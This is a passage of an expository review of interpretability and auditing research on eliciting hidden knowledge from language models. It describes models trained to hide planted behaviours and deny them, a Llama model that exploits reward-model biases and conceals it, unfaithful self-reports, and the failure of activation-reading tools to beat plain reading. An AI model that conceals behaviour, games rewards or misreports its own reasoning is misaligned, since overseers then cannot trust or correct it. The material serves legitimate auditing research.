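An even simpler baseline is to ask the model for hints about its secret word and have another model guess the word from them. A white-box method that only matched the guesser would be no evidence that reading activations had added anything. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) includes this comparison. It also shows that the logit lens probability of the secret word "smile" peaked clearly at around layers 30–37 while the model was writing hints.

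A tool's success also depends on how the researchers planted the secret. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. Their most effective auditing tools used other language models to write varied prompts. Models trained on invented documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made auditing harder. Cywiński and colleagues mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into two of their training sets, because training on a small, narrow set can leave a trace in the activations that makes white-box methods look better than they are.

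### A second persona to review the first

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) have a model review its own answers. They train a second, "honest" persona into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user. They then switch it on, and the persona reviews the answer, ending with "pass" or "fail".

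Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training tasks, each with one neutral set of instructions and one that encouraged a fault such as flattery. The target model answered each task under both sets. Claude then wrote the reviews, knowing which instructions had produced which answer. Dietz and colleagues told Claude this because the persona might otherwise become a human simulator by learning to imitate a reader who sees only the answer. As with ARC's proposals for better labels, the persona could still learn to imitate a better-informed reader.

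They tested the method on a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. Half of the test answers contained such a bias.

| Reviewer | Biased answers caught | Clean answers passed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the second persona | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
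| Second persona, adapter on for the whole text | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Second persona, adapter on only for the review | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

The "near 0%" that the paper's summary compares with 96% is the share of biased answers that the model admitted to. The ordinary Llama's 72.2% is the fairer baseline, though that model had no training as a reviewer. Giving an ordinary Llama the same training would have shown how much of the remaining gap came from reviewing skill rather than inside knowledge.

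The written reviews are more persuasive than the scores. They often named the particular bias, and many named the fictional Oxford study that the model had learned about in training. When asked about itself in an empty conversation, the persona sometimes listed several of the biases, which no outside reader could have known. This shows that the persona can recover facts stored in the model, but it could have judged each answer by comparing the text with the biases it knew about, without access to why the model wrote it.

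As the last two rows of the table show, the version that reads the activations that produced the answer was less accurate overall. The more accurate version keeps the adapter on while the model rereads the conversation, so the persona works from altered activations.

Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much the persona relied on the model's own reasoning. They swapped the instructions in their test data, so that answers appeared with instructions that hadn't produced them. A Gemma persona trained on Gemma's answers lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy. A Gemma persona trained and tested on answers from another model, Qwen, lost 4.5 points, though it could have had no inside knowledge of Qwen's answers. Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to knowledge of the model's own reasoning. This estimate is rough because the two losses come from different sets of answers.

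The persona was also bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training had included them, although it generalised well to other faults. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may invent a figure without representing it as false, so the persona would have nothing to disclose. They propose a harder exercise for future training, in which they remove the answer before the persona reports what the model intended. If the persona succeeded, that would be better evidence that it can access the model's own state, because it would have no answer to compare with its list of biases. Failure would suggest that it had been relying on the text of the answer.

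### Predicting what the model will do

Tests on planted behaviour don't show whether a tool works on a model that nobody has tampered with. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a procedure that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary models and finds its causes by experiment. It samples 30 responses to each prompt. An AI investigator picks out something unexpected, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

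In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's two inputs were called "max" and "min", although its output could be higher than "max". When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

CHIVE turns such experiments into a test for interpretability tools. The predictor here is an AI agent, not the SmartVault's model. It reads the conversation and estimates the chance that a given edit would substantially change the behaviour. The right answer is yes if the edit changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. Some predictors could also consult a tool up to five times. The table gives the predictors' AUCs on 1,294 such questions about Gemma.

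| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Some descriptions misled the predictor. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

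Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviour is easier to find than natural behaviour because narrow training leaves concepts in the activations that have no source in the prompt. An auditor looking for a secret word can pick out the concept that doesn't belong. Something in the prompt usually causes natural behaviour, so the concepts behind it don't stand out.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help people think of explanations. The autoencoder had appeared to help auditors trace Claude's Russian replies to faulty training examples. Karvonen and colleagues described only the odd behaviour to older Claude models and asked for possible causes. Opus 4.5 included the right one in its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.1 did so in all 10. The auditors might therefore have found the fault without the autoencoder, although its descriptions may still have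 reflected what the model had inferred.

These results count against using the tools to explain behaviour whose causes are visible in the prompt. They are less relevant to hidden thefts, where the evidence is in the predictor's activations but not in the footage. The test also excludes activation patching and other edits to the network, because they come close to running the experiment itself.

Even a tool that improves predictions might not be accurate. Lek and colleagues gave a reader only an autoencoder's description and asked whether the model would answer, refuse or request clarification. The reader predicted this fairly well for most models, even though the source text didn't support most of the claims in the descriptions.

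### Secrets that people can already name

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which the hidden knowledge is something people can describe, such as a secret word, a user's gender, a bias in a reward system or the wrong first digit in a quirky model's sum. Researchers have to be able to describe the secret so that they can put it into the training data and recognise it in a tool's output. The tests therefore exclude ontology mismatch. A tool could find every planted secret and still be useless for a predictor that represents the vault in variables nobody has named.

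The tests do check whether a tool depends on what the model says. A secret-keeping model denies what it knows, so a tool that only repeated the model's account of itself would fail. For a model that finds security holes and conceals some of them, detecting the concealment may be most of the problem, since a security hole is a human concept that the model presumably shares. How much the criticism matters depends on which danger a developer has in mind. In either case, repeated failure to find planted secrets is a good reason to distrust a tool, but a tool that succeeds might still be unable to translate an unfamiliar concept.

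### Waiting for the truth

Researchers can test a tool on some questions that people can't answer yet but will be able to answer later. If a model is better than people at predicting the answers, researchers can record the tool's reports in advance and score them once the answers are known. Nobody has to plant the knowledge, so the model may hold it in concepts of its own. Chess allows a version of this test, since researchers can play out AlphaZero's choices in positions that puzzle grandmasters.

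Suppose a model forecasts satellite images of storms better than any meteorologist, and researchers train a reporter on meteorologists' judgments to say whether hail will fall. They then examine 100 days when hail fell even though the meteorologists were confident it would not. The model forecast the storm well on 70 of those days and badly on the other 30. A human simulator would miss the hail on all 100. A direct translator should catch it on many of the 70 days and few of the 30, because it can report only what the model has worked out. A reporter that did equally well on both groups might be doing its own forecasting.

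The comparison with the model's mistakes is essential because the truth is only a substitute for the model's belief, and a faithful tool has to be wrong when the model is wrong. Even a good result would leave the SmartVault's owner with some doubt, because the vault's search procedure favours plans that look safe, whereas storms aren't selected to fool meteorologists. Some perfect thefts might also never be discovered.

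### Unfaithful self-reports

Researchers can also study a structural proxy, a problem that today's models already have and that arises from the same process as the future problem. Unlike a planted secret, it occurs naturally. For eliciting latent knowledge, a promising case is the unfaithful self-report, such as Claude's claim to have used schoolbook addition when it had added the numbers another way. Researchers would need to determine whether the process that produced the report was connected to the process it describes. A correct answer doesn't establish this, and neither does a consistent one, because a model can consistently give the explanation people expect.

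Researchers could look for how a model produces an expected but false account, and check whether it also has a separate, accurate representation. They could also train models to report their own workings in cases that experiments can check, then test them where the expected explanation is wrong. Reports that matched the real process in those cases would be evidence for elicitation. If the reports improved only where an informed outsider could have given the same explanation, that would be evidence against it.

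CHIVE provides some early evidence. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits to a prompt would change its behaviour. They then gave it moral questions in which the user had offered an opinion, and asked whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, it always answered yes. After training, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it hadn't.

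Another experiment suggests that an outsider could learn this apparent self-knowledge from the same examples. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with data about Llama's. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. The researchers note that others have found such an advantage in a narrower task, and that it might appear with more training data.
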